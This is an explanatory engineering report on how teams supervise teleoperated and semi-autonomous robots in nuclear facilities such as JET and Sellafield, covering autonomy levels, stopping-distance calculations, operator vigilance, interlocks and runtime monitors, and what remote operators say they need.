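# Supervising semi-autonomous robots in hazardous nuclear facilities: what engineering teams need to know

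## What supervising a robot in a nuclear facility involves

Nuclear operators use remotely controlled machines to inspect, maintain, alter and dismantle plant that people can enter only briefly or not at all. Most work by *teleoperation*, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements from a distance. A *semi-autonomous robot* plans or carries out some of the steps itself, while a person sets goals, approves, watches or takes over. The *supervisor* is the person who watches during a job and can stop the robot or take over. The *engineering team* consists of the supervisor and the people who rely on the same cameras, sensors and software but don't operate the controls: support engineers, radiation protection staff, plant staff and the owner of the *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

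### Why robots do this work

The most direct reason for using a robot is radiation dose. UK law limits adults who work with radiation to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, and employers usually set lower limits. In early 1998, the dose rate inside the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in Oxfordshire, was 4.5 mSv an hour because experiments with tritium fuel had made the vessel radioactive. A person working there would have reached JET's own yearly limit within two hours, according to *Teleoperation in use at the Joint European Torus* (Rolfe, 1999).

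British sites must keep doses as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), as well as under a limit. When JET's engineers planned a refit of the vessel's inner wall some ten years later, they worked to a target of 2 mSv per person for the whole shutdown. At the 1998 dose rate, a person would have reached that in 27 minutes. Allan, Loving and colleagues (2010) explain in *Remote Handling Installation of Diagnostics in the JET Tokamak* that instruments installed by hand would have cost less to design, but the workforce would have taken a higher total dose. The engineers chose remote installation, so they had to design the instruments so that the robot could install them, with cable modules that connect electrically as the manipulator fits them.

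Contamination is a separate hazard. Radioactive dust or liquid sticks to tools, clothing and skin, and people can carry it out of the area or breathe it in. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria, has hundreds of disused gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Some are 60 years old and hold contaminated pipework or sharp objects, and a cut through a glove can let contamination straight into the body.

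UKRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear (RAIN)*, the public record of a British research programme, lists restricted entry, disordered surroundings and a lack of lighting, power or communications among the usual difficulties. It describes jobs ranging from mapping dose rates and inspecting vessels to cutting, sorting and moving waste, with urgent repairs in operating stations as a possible later use. One of the programme's robots, MIRRAX, went into a reprocessing building at Sellafield that nobody had entered for many years and collected the data for a three-dimensional image of it.

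### What robots have done, and how much they decided

JET has the longest record. In 1998 it needed a new divertor, the ring of tiled modules at the bottom of the vessel that controls impurities in the hot gas. Mascot, a two-armed manipulator on the end of a jointed boom ten metres long, removed 144 modules and installed 192 of a new type. Including smaller jobs, it handled more than 450 components in 15 weeks. Rolfe logged the time for every operation. Mascot removed the old modules at 0.43 an hour, while one team of people had installed the same type by hand at 0.38 an hour in about 1996. The comparison slightly favours Mascot, because it sets removal against installation and counts one team when two usually worked at once. Mascot was slower on more delicate work. It replaced small electrical sockets at half the estimated manual rate, and a full inspection of the vessel took 16 hours instead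 of 8, though it left a complete video record.

The machines have little autonomy. Apart from a few automatic functions, Mascot copies the movements of an operator's hands and pushes back against them when it touches something. The boom replays paths that engineers recorded in advance. An operator has to select, start and watch each path because the control system "is not aware of the environment", as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported of the later refit.

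Rolfe credits this arrangement for the crews' ability to cope when the plan failed. They had 390 written procedures and had rehearsed the work in a full-size mock-up, but they still discovered ten tasks only after work in the vessel had started. In one, a waveguide (a metal duct for radio waves) trapped a divertor module behind it, and one of the waveguide's bolts would not undo even close to the torque at which it would yield. The engineers spent three days preparing levers, a cutting tool and a borescope (a thin viewing tube for narrow gaps). Using the borescope, they found that the mounting bracket had bent and was putting a large strain on the waveguide. Mascot levered the waveguide over to relieve the strain, and the bolt came free. Rolfe was judging a system he helped to run, and in 1998 there was no autonomous system to compare it with, but it is hard to see how a robot that only replayed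 recorded movements could have diagnosed the bent bracket.

The refit of the inner wall was much larger, involving more than 7,000 components (Nuclear Engineering International gives weights from 100 grams to 130 kilograms). JET ended its plasma experiments in December 2023, and its owner, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), turned to dismantling it. UKAEA's *Upgrades make JET’s Remote Handling capabilities one of the most advanced* (2024) reports more than 400,000 hours of work on the remote handling system, including a complete overhaul of Mascot, whose operator still feels and directs each action. In Scott's *Refreshed priorities for JET Decommissioning and Repurposing (JDR)*, the programme's director reports that crews have since removed 66 sample tiles and components. UKAEA's *JET Decommissioning and Repurposing* sets out plans to remove about 3,000 more in the four years from April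 2026. Scott adds that some of the programme's other projects have had to wait for money.

Refurbishing CANDU reactors, a Canadian design that uses natural uranium and heavy water, is more repetitive. The fuel sits in horizontal channels, which all need new tubes after some decades. Darlington in Ontario, which began the first of its four refurbishments in 2016, has 480 channels in each reactor. Specialised tools on a platform at the reactor face cut, pull and insert the tubes in sequences that engineers have worked out and tried on a mock-up. The tools can repeat a programmed motion because the channels are nearly alike. People decide when each step may begin and what to do if a tube sticks.

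The engineering firm AtkinsRéalis deployed a robotic arm on an old glovebox at Sellafield in November 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield*. A 2023 demonstration had shown that operators could use the arm, which works inside a containment sleeve, to move equipment, take swabs, decontaminate surfaces and scan for radiation. In the active trial, on two gloveboxes, engineers drove the arm while Sellafield's glovebox operators advised them, according to Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO*. Both accounts describe people controlling the arm remotely, and neither mentions the robot planning any step itself.

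The companies that built and bought the system call it a success. They report that the project finished four months early and under budget, and that the glovebox stayed sealed throughout. These results support the claim that such an arm can work in an active glovebox, but they give little indication of how often the operators misjudged a movement. In July 2025, AtkinsRéalis extended its partnership with Kinova, which makes the arm, by three years (AtkinsRéalis, 2025). Further use at Sellafield is still only a recommendation on AtkinsRéalis's project page. The size of the possible market is also uncertain, because the number of gloveboxes on the site is given as more than 300 on that page and more than 700 in Nuclear Engineering International.

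Robots have had more freedom elsewhere. UKRI records that CARMA, a floor-surveying robot, was the first fully autonomous robot in an active facility at Sellafield. At JET, a four-legged Spot robot inspected the hall around the reactor during a 35-day trial, according to The European's *Give the Dog a Bone*. Engineering Update's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* describes how it mapped the hall, took sensor readings and avoided the people working there. But when a Spot at Sellafield swabbed a surface for contamination, its arm followed the hand movements of an operator, who felt the contact through the controller, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*. In these few cases, robots have moved autonomously to inspect and measure, while operators have mostly directed the gripping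 and unbolting.

The exception is plant that engineers designed for automation from the start. Sellafield has finished a year of tests on 50 fully automated gloveboxes, which are to repack more than 30,000 packages of plutonium. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield plutonium gloveboxes pass the test* gives 2029 as the planned start of operation. On a new production line, the machine handles known objects in known places, but the semi-autonomous robots in the rest of this report have to work in less predictable surroundings, such as a 60-year-old glovebox or a damaged waveguide.

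### Who relies on the robot's information

*Operational Experience from the JET Remote Handling Tile Exchange* (Cusack, Brown and colleagues, 1998) describes the four-person crews that worked at JET in 1998. An Operations Engineer made sure that the crew followed the correct procedure and completed the task safely. A deputy adjusted the camera views, kept the log, reported faults and acted as a second check on safety. One operator drove the boom and constantly monitored its clearance from the vessel. The other operated Mascot and needed about fifteen minutes' rest in every four hours because of eye strain or aching hands. The best operators of both machines were the workshop technicians who maintained them. Outside the crew, on-call engineers traced faults to a replaceable part, and health physics (radiation protection) staff serviced an air sampler that Mascot placed in the vessel overnight.

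A semi-autonomous robot takes over some of the operators' manual work. People still have to judge clearances and notice when a bolt is binding, and the supervisor does most of this. The table lists the decision each team member makes.

| Role | Decision | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Let the robot continue, stop it, or take over | Its position, its next movement, and any sign that the job is departing from the plan |
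| Support engineer | Carry on with a fault, repair it, or withdraw the robot | Fault records, motor currents, temperatures, the state of cables and tools |
| Radiation protection staff | Allow people near the work or the removed parts, and on what conditions | Dose rates, contamination readings, and where and when the robot took them |
| Plant staff | Confirm that the plant is ready for the job, or call a halt | The state of ventilation, power, lifting gear and neighbouring work |
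| Owner of the safety case | Accept that the job still fits the safety argument, or require a new assessment | Changes to the robot, its software or the task, and records of unexpected behaviour |

On a small job, one person may hold two of these posts. The regulator is not part of the team, though its inspectors may ask for the same records. One reading can inform several decisions. If the dose rate rises as a part comes loose, radiation protection staff may want more shielding on the waste container, the support engineer will worry about the camera's electronics, and the owner of the safety case has to check whether it was based on a lower figure.

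### What distance takes away

An operator working through a robot needs substitutes for the sight, sound and touch that a fitter at a bench relies on. JET's crews used an eight-camera viewing system inside the vessel in 1998, and they had 16 camera angles and a virtual-reality view from above for the later refit. Mascot's force feedback, whose sensitivity Rolfe gives as 100 grams per arm, replaced some of the sense of touch. Even with these aids, an operator needed about three months of training to reach the precision that JET required, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

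The people in the control room need *situation awareness*. They have to know what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Even with a clear camera view of a wrench on a bolt, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether the bolt is turning or the wrench is slipping.

Distance can also delay the supervisor's response. *Latency* is the delay between an event at the robot and its display, or between a command and its effect. If the picture is half a second old, the arm has moved further by the time the supervisor sees it near a wall, and a stop command also takes time to arrive.

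Finally, nobody can walk in and fetch a broken machine. During JET's 1998 shutdown, a motor wire failed on the boom's camera arm, and the arm stuck in a position that kept the boom from leaving the vessel. The crew used Mascot to push the arm back into its stowed position. The last resort would have been to send a second manipulator through the opposite port. This happened even though the boom and Mascot were both available at least 98% of the time. At Fukushima Daiichi, the operators of the wrecked reactors have had to leave robots behind.

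A *safe state* is a condition in which the team can leave the robot without causing harm. A robot that has stopped may not be in one. JET's boom had stopped, but it was blocking its own way out. Stopping with a heavy component half unbolted is even worse.

### Transparency, explanation and trust

Here, *transparency* means how much a system lets the people responsible for it know about its state, next actions, reasons and limits. Researchers have not settled on one definition. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers equate transparency with predictability, some with users understanding the robot's abilities and intentions, and others with the robot explaining its actions. Recent work tends to combine these into what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. For nuclear work, the definition must also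 include the robot's limits, because a supervisor who knows the robot's plan also needs to know, for example, that its depth camera cannot measure shiny steel.

An *explanation*, which is narrower than transparency, is the system's answer to why it acted, or why it cannot act, in a certain way. A live display of gripper force adds to transparency but does not explain the robot's behavior. Conversely, a robot may correctly explain why it is refusing a movement while its screen shows a frozen picture.

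Whether an answer explains anything depends on who receives it. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) includes a working group's definition of an explanation. A representation of some information explains a matter to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the matter. In the group's example, a car's navigation system routes the car off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The log of traffic messages explains the detour to an engineer, while a driver needs a symbol for an accident on the map. The definition leaves the meaning of "understand" to psychologists, so designers cannot use it alone to determine whether a message works. It does require them to specify who the message is for, and the table above lists five possible readers.

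*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on the robot. *Trustworthiness* means that the robot will do what the team relies on it to do, in the stated conditions. People can trust a robot too much or too little. A supervisor who has watched a hundred clean movements may stop checking the camera just as a gripper pad wears through, while another may insist on driving by hand a movement that the robot makes more accurately. More information does not necessarily correct these mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that transparency can itself produce overtrust or overwhelm people with detail. Their questionnaire, developed with 1,223 participants, measures *perceived* transparency, and a person can find a robot clear but still be wrong about what it will do.

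### The running example

This report uses one imaginary job as an example throughout. A bolted component inside the vessel of a shut-down reactor needs replacing, and the radiation dose rate is too high for people to enter. A two-armed robot, the *work robot*, replaces the component. One arm steadies it while the other undoes the bolts. Both arms then lift the old component into a shielded container and fit the new one. A second robot, the *camera robot*, carries cameras and a dose meter.

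Much of this comes from JET, where the tools held the weight of a module while the Mascot manipulator turned the module's bolts. Mascot also held the dose meter, an ordinary hand-held one, in its gripper. A camera showed the dial, and the operator used the manipulator to change the scale by turning a plastic knob. Having the camera robot hold the meter leaves both working arms free but gives the supervisor a second machine to watch.

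Both robots can plan their own movements between positions that the supervisor has approved. The supervisor's screens show the camera pictures beside a *digital twin*, a computer model of the robots and their surroundings kept up to date with sensor data. The model can show a *preview* of the work robot's planned movement, which operators also call "ghost mode". Two kinds of protection work without the supervisor. An *interlock* physically or electrically prevents an unsafe action, whatever the software commands; here, it keeps the gripper closed while the robot carries a load. A *runtime monitor*, which is a separate program or device, checks during the job that the robot stays within stated limits, such as a maximum force on a bolt or a minimum distance from the vessel wall.

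Suppose one bolt does not turn. The work robot reaches its force limit and stops, with the component still hanging from the remaining bolts. The supervisor has to choose whether to try again, change tools or withdraw the robot. The support engineer asks whether the bolt has seized or the wrench has slipped. Radiation protection staff want to know whether the dose rate has changed since the first bolts came out, and the owner of the safety case has to say whether anyone may raise the force limit.

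## Dividing the work between the robot and the team

Replacing the bolted component takes several steps, and the robot can safely have more freedom in some than in others. If the camera robot moves to the wrong viewpoint, it can move back, but nobody can restore the thread after the work robot wrenches the component off a seized bolt. A team that picks one level of autonomy for the whole job will either give the robot too much freedom in the difficult steps or make people drive it by hand through the easy ones.

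### Levels of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea manipulators in 1978. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts and ignores the person. In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the boundary that matters most to a supervisor is between levels five and six. A level-five system acts only if a person approves, while a level-six system allows a limited time for a veto and then acts, even if the supervisor's screen has frozen.

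*Review of Regulatory Issues of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* recommends that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, help develop a classification of robots by degree of autonomy. But a single label for a whole robot is not much use for planning a job, because the same robot may measure an object and plan a cut without help, but fire its laser only after someone approves. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

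Most robot work in nuclear facilities uses teleoperation or one of two arrangements in which the robot plans its own movements. In *approved automatic movement*, the robot plans one movement, the supervisor checks and approves it, and the robot carries it out and then waits. In *supervised autonomy*, the robot works through several steps and decides the details within set limits, while the supervisor watches and can stop it.

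The University of Birmingham's *Our technologies* describes two ways to combine manual and automatic control. In *shared control*, the operator moves the gripper towards an object while software turns the gripper to match the object's angle. In *variable autonomy*, the operator can switch between the joystick and automatic driving at any time.

### Choosing for each step

Which arrangement suits a step depends on four things. One is how well the team knows the surroundings, because the robot's planned path relies on a model of them. Luckcuck (2019), in *Workshop Report*, summarises a meeting in Manchester at which nuclear operators, researchers and ONR staff discussed four robots. One concern raised there was that heat and plasma forces can warp the inside of a fusion reactor, so a robot using an old model may plan a path into the wall. A fresh scan reduces this risk, but it can't show the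 back of a component or the condition of a screw thread.

Contact also makes a step harder to automate. In open space the robot only has to get the geometry right, but once it touches something, the result also depends on friction, how far the parts bend and whether they are stuck. Participants in the Manchester workshop saw path planning as the main use for autonomy in their four cases.

The team also has to ask whether it can undo the step. A cut is permanent, so someone has to approve it beforehand, and something physical should limit where the cutter can reach, but a person doesn't necessarily have to steer it. Finally, the team has to work out how much time a person would have to intervene, which depends mostly on speed and clearance.

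The table applies these tests to the running example. The entries are judgements, and the operators may well disagree with some of them, which is a good reason to interview the operators before settling the plan.

| Step | Surroundings | Contact | Can the team undo it? | Time to intervene | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera robot moves between viewpoints | Fresh scan, open space | No | Yes | Several seconds | Supervised autonomy |
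| Work robot approaches the component | Fresh scan, tight near the wall | No | Yes | Seconds, then less near the wall | Approved automatic movement |
| One arm takes hold of the component | Position known to some millimetres | Yes | Yes, while the bolts hold | Less than a second | Shared control |
| Other arm undoes the bolts | Condition of threads unknown | Yes | Partly | Less than a second if a bolt binds | Teleoperation for the first bolt, then approved automatic movement, one bolt at a time |
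| Both arms pull the component free | Back of the component hidden | Yes | Seldom | Less than a second if it snags | Teleoperation |
| Both arms carry it to the container | Fresh scan, but the load blocks some cameras | No | Yes | Seconds at low speed | Approved automatic movement |
| Both arms fit the new component | Mounting surface newly exposed | Yes | Partly | Less than a second if it jams | Teleoperation |

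The division of work can change during the job. If the first bolt comes out at the expected torque, the team has some reason to let the robot undo the second. If the third needs twice that torque, the operator should take over again. Before the job starts, the team should write down the torque at which the operator takes over, because during the job there will be pressure to let the robot carry on.

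A team with no experience of automating a task can start with software that only recommends actions while a skilled operator does the work, a suggestion Luckcuck records. The engineers can then compare the software's recommendations with the operator's choices at little risk. However, operators who dislike the idea may describe their work incompletely, leaving the software with a poor model of the task.

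### The four systems at the Manchester workshop

The workshop took place on 12 April 2019. Its four cases show where nuclear organisations drew the line in practice.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) presented Mascot, JET's hand-driven manipulator. The only automatic function Luckcuck names is a return to a "home" position, and he mentions no interlock on the arms. This division of work is reasonable under the four tests because Mascot spends much of its time touching components that may have shifted or bent. Mascot was still under manual control when it returned to JET in 2024, after what UKAEA describes as nearly a decade away.

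The National Nuclear Laboratory's laser cutter was a robot arm for cutting experiments on radioactive material. In manual mode, the operator planned the cutting path. In semi-autonomous mode, the operator selected only the start and end of the cut, and the system planned the path between them. The operator could watch a virtual run before approving the real one. Hardware interlocks kept people out whenever the laser was on or the arm was moving. The laser could fire only when it pointed at a reinforced plate at the back of the cutting area, so a bad plan could not send the beam through the wall of the room.

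The University of Birmingham describes a very similar system, which has cut curved steel in a radioactive cell at the laboratory's Preston site. The operator picks a cutting plane with two mouse clicks. The software then finds the points to cut, sets the laser's distance from the surface, keeps the beam at right angles to the steel and plans joint movements that avoid collisions. *D1.2*, from Britain's National Centre for Nuclear Robotics (NCNR), describes software by the same Birmingham group in which the operator sets the start and end points of the cut on a three-dimensional image. Both may be later versions of the workshop's machine, although neither account mentions a link.

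Sellafield's laser cutting system did more of the work itself. It scanned a waste item, which was then clamped to a turntable. The system planned the cuts from the scan, cut up the item and put the pieces in a drum. The operator could step through the plan or let it run from start to finish. Nobody could enter the room during normal operation, and a "fuse curtain" shut off the power if the laser cut outside the safe area.

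Sellafield's Alpha Active Demonstrator, which is probably the same project, uses a laser on a six-jointed arm to cut up gloveboxes contaminated with plutonium. According to Lasermet (2021), which supplied the enclosure, interlocks allow the laser to fire only when all the doors are closed, and circuits around the inner surfaces shut it off within 50 milliseconds if the beam hits them. Lasermet expected tests on contaminated gloveboxes in early 2022. The team finished its first glovebox four years later, cutting it up and packaging it remotely, and has started on a second, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Sellafield pioneers safer, smarter ‘flat pack’ approach* (2026). This shows that the method works, but one glovebox is too few to show how often it fails.

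The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, was developing a remotely operated arm to handle radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. Wallwork and Ross (2019), in *Robotics Safety Philosophy*, state that the arm had no automation. The operator directed every movement through a controller with force feedback.

Their main protection was to keep people out of the room while the arm was working, with interlocks and room sensors among the options. They treated the arm's own safeguards, such as speed limits and stopping on unexpected contact, as *defence in depth*, or extra layers behind the main protection. These are still needed because the arm is strong enough to break the box. Luckcuck points out that an operator using the arm could break it by accident more easily than someone working through gloves.

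AWE planned a demonstrator with the Manufacturing Technology Centre (MTC) for August 2019. MTC has since described a remote handling demonstrator with force feedback, but its description does not name AWE. Other engineers have gone further and are developing a robotic glovebox that uses AI to help prepare and process nuclear material (Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*).

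In all four cases, people still chose the task. The two laser cutters had the most autonomy, even though cutting is irreversible, because the designers could scan the object first and set hard limits on where the beam could go. Designers can do neither for a seized bolt behind a component.

### How much room the supervisor needs

Suppose the supervisor sees the work robot's elbow heading for the vessel wall and presses stop. The arm keeps moving at full speed through the display delay, the supervisor's reaction time and the command delay, and then it brakes. If it slows down at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v*, braking takes a time *v*/*a* at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds a distance of *v*²/2*a*. The total is:

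*stopping distance = v × (display delay + reaction time + command delay) + v² / 2a*

An arm moving at 50 mm/s travels 62.5 mm before it starts to brake if the display delay is 0.2 seconds, the supervisor's reaction time is 1.0 second and the command delay is 0.05 seconds. Braking at 250 mm/s² adds 5 mm, for a total of 67.5 mm. The digital twin may also show the wall slightly out of position, and allowing 20 mm for that error brings the required clearance to 87.5 mm.

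At 10 mm/s, the arm travels 12.5 mm before braking and 0.2 mm while braking. With the same allowance for error, the required clearance falls to 32.7 mm, but a two-metre movement takes 200 seconds instead of 40.

Better brakes would hardly help, because at the higher speed the supervisor's reaction time alone accounts for 50 of the 67.5 mm. The team can also use the calculation to find how fast the arm may move in a given gap. With 50 mm of clearance, the limit is about 23 mm/s. With 20 mm or less, the error allowance takes up the whole gap, so no speed is slow enough.

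These numbers are illustrative, and a team has to measure its own. The speed should be that of the fastest-moving point, which may be the far end of a long component and not the gripper. Braking tests should use the heaviest load, because a loaded arm may take longer to stop. Teleoperation still leaves the operator with a delayed picture, but they can move the robot a few millimetres, wait for the picture to catch up and move it again.

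The formula gives no protection once the robot is touching something. Suppose the wrench and bolt together flex by one millimetre for every 100 newtons of force. If the arm keeps pushing at 10 mm/s, the force rises by 1,000 newtons a second. By the time a stop command arrives 1.25 seconds later, the force has risen by 1,250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 125 kg load.

### The case for more autonomy

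Robots don't get tired or take short cuts. Luckcuck reports that some workshop participants expected a fully autonomous robot to make fewer errors and simplify the safety case, because it would perform the task the same way every time. It could also work day and night. For some tasks, manual control is a poor alternative. The University of Birmingham argues that cutting and grasping with a joystick and camera images can be extremely slow or impossible.

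The clearest public example of the gains is another Sellafield machine, which cuts up skips, the metal containers from an old fuel storage pond. The skips differ slightly in size and some are damaged, so the robots can't repeat one recorded routine. Engineering Update's *FANUC reliability underpins autonomous laser cutting cell for Sellafield* describes how one robot scans the skip, and software compares the scan with a reference skip and adjusts the cuts. A second robot then cuts the skip into panels with a laser. The first robot swaps its scanner for an electromagnet and packs the panels into another skip, while a gamma camera identifies any that are too radioactive to go with the rest. Operators run the cell from a control room 100 metres away.

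The company that built the cell says cutting up and repacking a skip takes 60 minutes, compared with about a month by hand. Much of that month was due to dose limits, which allowed workers with angle grinders to stay only for very short periods. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *How active demonstrators are challenging the norm at Sellafield* gives the facility's capacity as two skips a week. If both figures are right, the robots are busy for about two hours a week and something else limits output, so a faster robot would make little difference. A team should find out where its own time goes before it uses speed to justify more autonomy.

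The reduction in dose can't be credited to autonomy either. Wallwork and Ross estimated the effects of accidents at AWE's glovebox if nothing was done to reduce them. A release of breathable material would give a worker at the box between 20 and 350 mSv, but they marked the hazard as not applicable for a remote operator. The arm had no automation, so the whole benefit came from distance. Autonomy and Verification, the research group behind the workshop, listed the need to justify the benefits of autonomy in the nuclear sector among the workshop's outcomes.

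### What happens to the people who watch

More autonomy leaves the supervisor with less to do, and people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second.

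Reliable automation can make this worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the gauges. Participants noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes, but there was no such difference when watching the gauges was the only task. This suggests that a supervisor who also keeps the log and answers the telephone is much more likely to miss a fault than one who only watches the robot.

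Research on self-driving cars gives an idea of how long it takes to regain control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found an average of about three seconds across earlier experiments. In their own simulator, 26 drivers who were under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. With a three-second reaction, the clearance at 50 mm/s rises from 87.5 to 187.5 mm. With 25.7 seconds it would be more than 1.3 metres, though that driver was in no hurry. A supervisor can also press stop much faster than they can take over, because they need only suspect that something is wrong and don't have to know where the arms, the load and the cables are.

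Skills also fade, at different rates. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots were a little rusty at flying by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. If robot operators are similar, occasional practice at driving the arm won't be enough. They also need practice at working out why a bolt won't turn, as JET's crew had to do with the trapped waveguide.

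None of these experiments involved a nuclear robot, so their numbers don't belong in a safety case. But they give good reason to doubt the one-second reaction time when a supervisor has spent an hour watching a robot do everything right. They also undermine the use of remote control as a backup for a fully autonomous robot, because the operator rarely drives the robot and has to take over when something has already gone wrong.

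### When the supervisor cannot be the safeguard

A safety argument should not rely on a person's intervention if the gap is smaller than the required clearance, or if harm can happen before a stop command takes effect, as with a laser beam, a dropped load and most jams during contact. It also should not rely on intervention if the supervisor has other duties, or if a failed link would leave the robot moving with nobody able to stop it.

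In these cases the team can slow the robot down or create more room, but it will often need a device that acts without the supervisor. At an arm speed of 50 mm/s, a runtime monitor that triggers after 50 milliseconds would stop the arm within 7.5 mm, compared with 67.5 mm for the supervisor. For the bolts, a clutch that slips at a set torque is simpler and faster than any stop button. The interlock that keeps the gripper closed protects the load even if the supervisor presses the wrong control.

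Luckcuck reports a suggestion that independent monitors could warn skilled operators of an approaching error, so that nobody would have to watch every movement. This would suit the camera robot in open space, where a person has several seconds to respond. Near the vessel wall, the monitor has to stop the arm automatically and notify the supervisor afterwards. The monitor also needs its own distance sensor. If it relies on distances from the digital twin that the robot used to plan the movement, it will have the same 20 mm error and may let the arm hit the wall.

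## Finding out what the team needs to know

The plan for replacing the component sets out who moves the robot at each step, but not what people need to know at that step. It is safer for designers to start with the decisions people have to make, then work out what information each decision requires. If they started with the data the robot already produces and fit it onto the screens, nobody would notice a missing item until someone needed it.

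### From decisions to questions

The team first lists the roles and the decisions that go with them. Job titles are a poor guide to both. In the glovebox trial AtkinsRéalis ran at Sellafield, engineers drove the arm and glovebox operators advised them, so interviewing only "the operator" would have missed one group or the other. People also change roles. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems, many in defence and intelligence, and all but two had experience in more than one role. People in different roles sometimes wanted the same explanation, so one display may serve several decisions.

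Next, the team walks each person through the job, first as planned and then with things going wrong. The written procedure provides the planned version, and a failure analysis can provide the things that go wrong. In a University of York project part-funded by British nuclear organisations, engineers used two kinds of analysis on an autonomous robot. In Functional Failure Analysis, engineers examine how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. In a Software Hazard Operability Study (SHARD), they look for faults in the information passing through the software, such as a value that is late, missing or wrong. For the work robot's bolt-turning function, these methods might identify a slipping wrench, a binding thread and a torque reading that freezes at its last good value. The frozen reading deserves its own walk-through because the screen would look normal.

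The interviewer stops the scenario at each decision and writes down the question the person asks, the answer they need and the time they have. People should answer in their own words before they see a list of possible features. The interviewer then asks what the person would do after each possible answer. If they would do the same thing whatever the answer, the information does not belong on their live screen, though someone else may need it in the log. If the answer would have to arrive within a fraction of a second, an automatic device should do the job instead of relying on a display.

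It also helps to ask each person whom they will have to explain the robot to. Participants in Hoffman and colleagues' study spoke more often about other people's need to understand a system than about their own. A red light may be enough for a supervisor to halt the job, but the supervisor will need more information to brief the owner of the safety case.

Finally, the team ranks the questions by what could happen if nobody could answer them, not by how many people ask them, because only the radiation protection staff may ask about a meter's range. But the team still has to leave some things out. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes an exercise with KHG, Germany's nuclear emergency service, in which the operator had to drive the robot and make sense of its surroundings at the same time. KHG clearly preferred simple robots that are easy to learn.

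### What 13 remote operators asked for

A team can compare its own answers with those in a 2023 interview study of 13 people from Britain and the United States who regularly operated remote manipulators. Four worked in nuclear reactor maintenance or decommissioning, three in underwater operations and three in bomb disposal. The other three were surgeons. The nuclear operators all used two-armed manipulators with force feedback.

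The video interviews lasted 47 minutes on average. The interviewer asked what made the operators confident in their machines, how they dealt with delay, how quickly they had to act and when they would let the machine take the lead. The interviewer also listed possible features, including previews, virtual reality and several kinds of force feedback, and asked which were useful.

The researchers grouped the answers into requirements and judged from the context how strongly each person wanted each one. A "must have" scored 3, a "should have" 2, a "could have" 1 and a "will not have" −3. They divided the total by the number of people in the group, including those who had not mentioned the requirement:

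*score = (3 × must + 2 × should + could − 3 × will not) / number of participants*

Three nuclear operators said they must have an engineering understanding of the system, and the fourth did not mention it, which gives (3 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 9/4 = 2.25. The researchers treated scores above 2 as mandatory and scores from 1.5 to 2 as high priority. These are the nuclear results:

| Requirement | Must | Should | Not mentioned | Score |
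|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering understanding of what the system and tools can and cannot do | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Experience of the system with few faults or unrequested movements | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Physical stops that nobody can override | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Fixed cameras that give a constant overview | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Tests of new components in simulation | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| A support team to share responsibilities | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
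| A preview ("ghost mode") of the manipulator's movements | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |
| A virtual model, accurate to within 20 mm, for planning and large movements in free space | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Force feedback | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Force feedback that the operator can adjust | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.50 |

The operators mentioned engineering understanding, physical stops and the support team, although none of these was on the interviewer's list of features. They are therefore better evidence of what the operators had in mind than cameras and previews, which were on the list. A display cannot provide most of the understanding the operators asked for, which comes from training, time on the machine and contact with the people who built it.

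The surgeons were less interested in how their machines worked than the nuclear operators, who had to diagnose and repair faults themselves, because the surgeons could rely on the supplier's engineers. A supervisor whose robot comes from a contractor may rely on the contractor's engineers in the same way. Two of the three surgeons wanted a system that reports its physical configuration, its health and the reasons for its decisions, and one wanted an expert to be able to compare what the robot "thinks it's doing" with what it is actually doing.

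The fixed cameras solve a problem that a designer could easily miss. Nuclear operators lost track of which way was down after they rotated a camera view. If they then switched force feedback back on and braced in the wrong direction, the manipulator could fall and hit something in less than a second.

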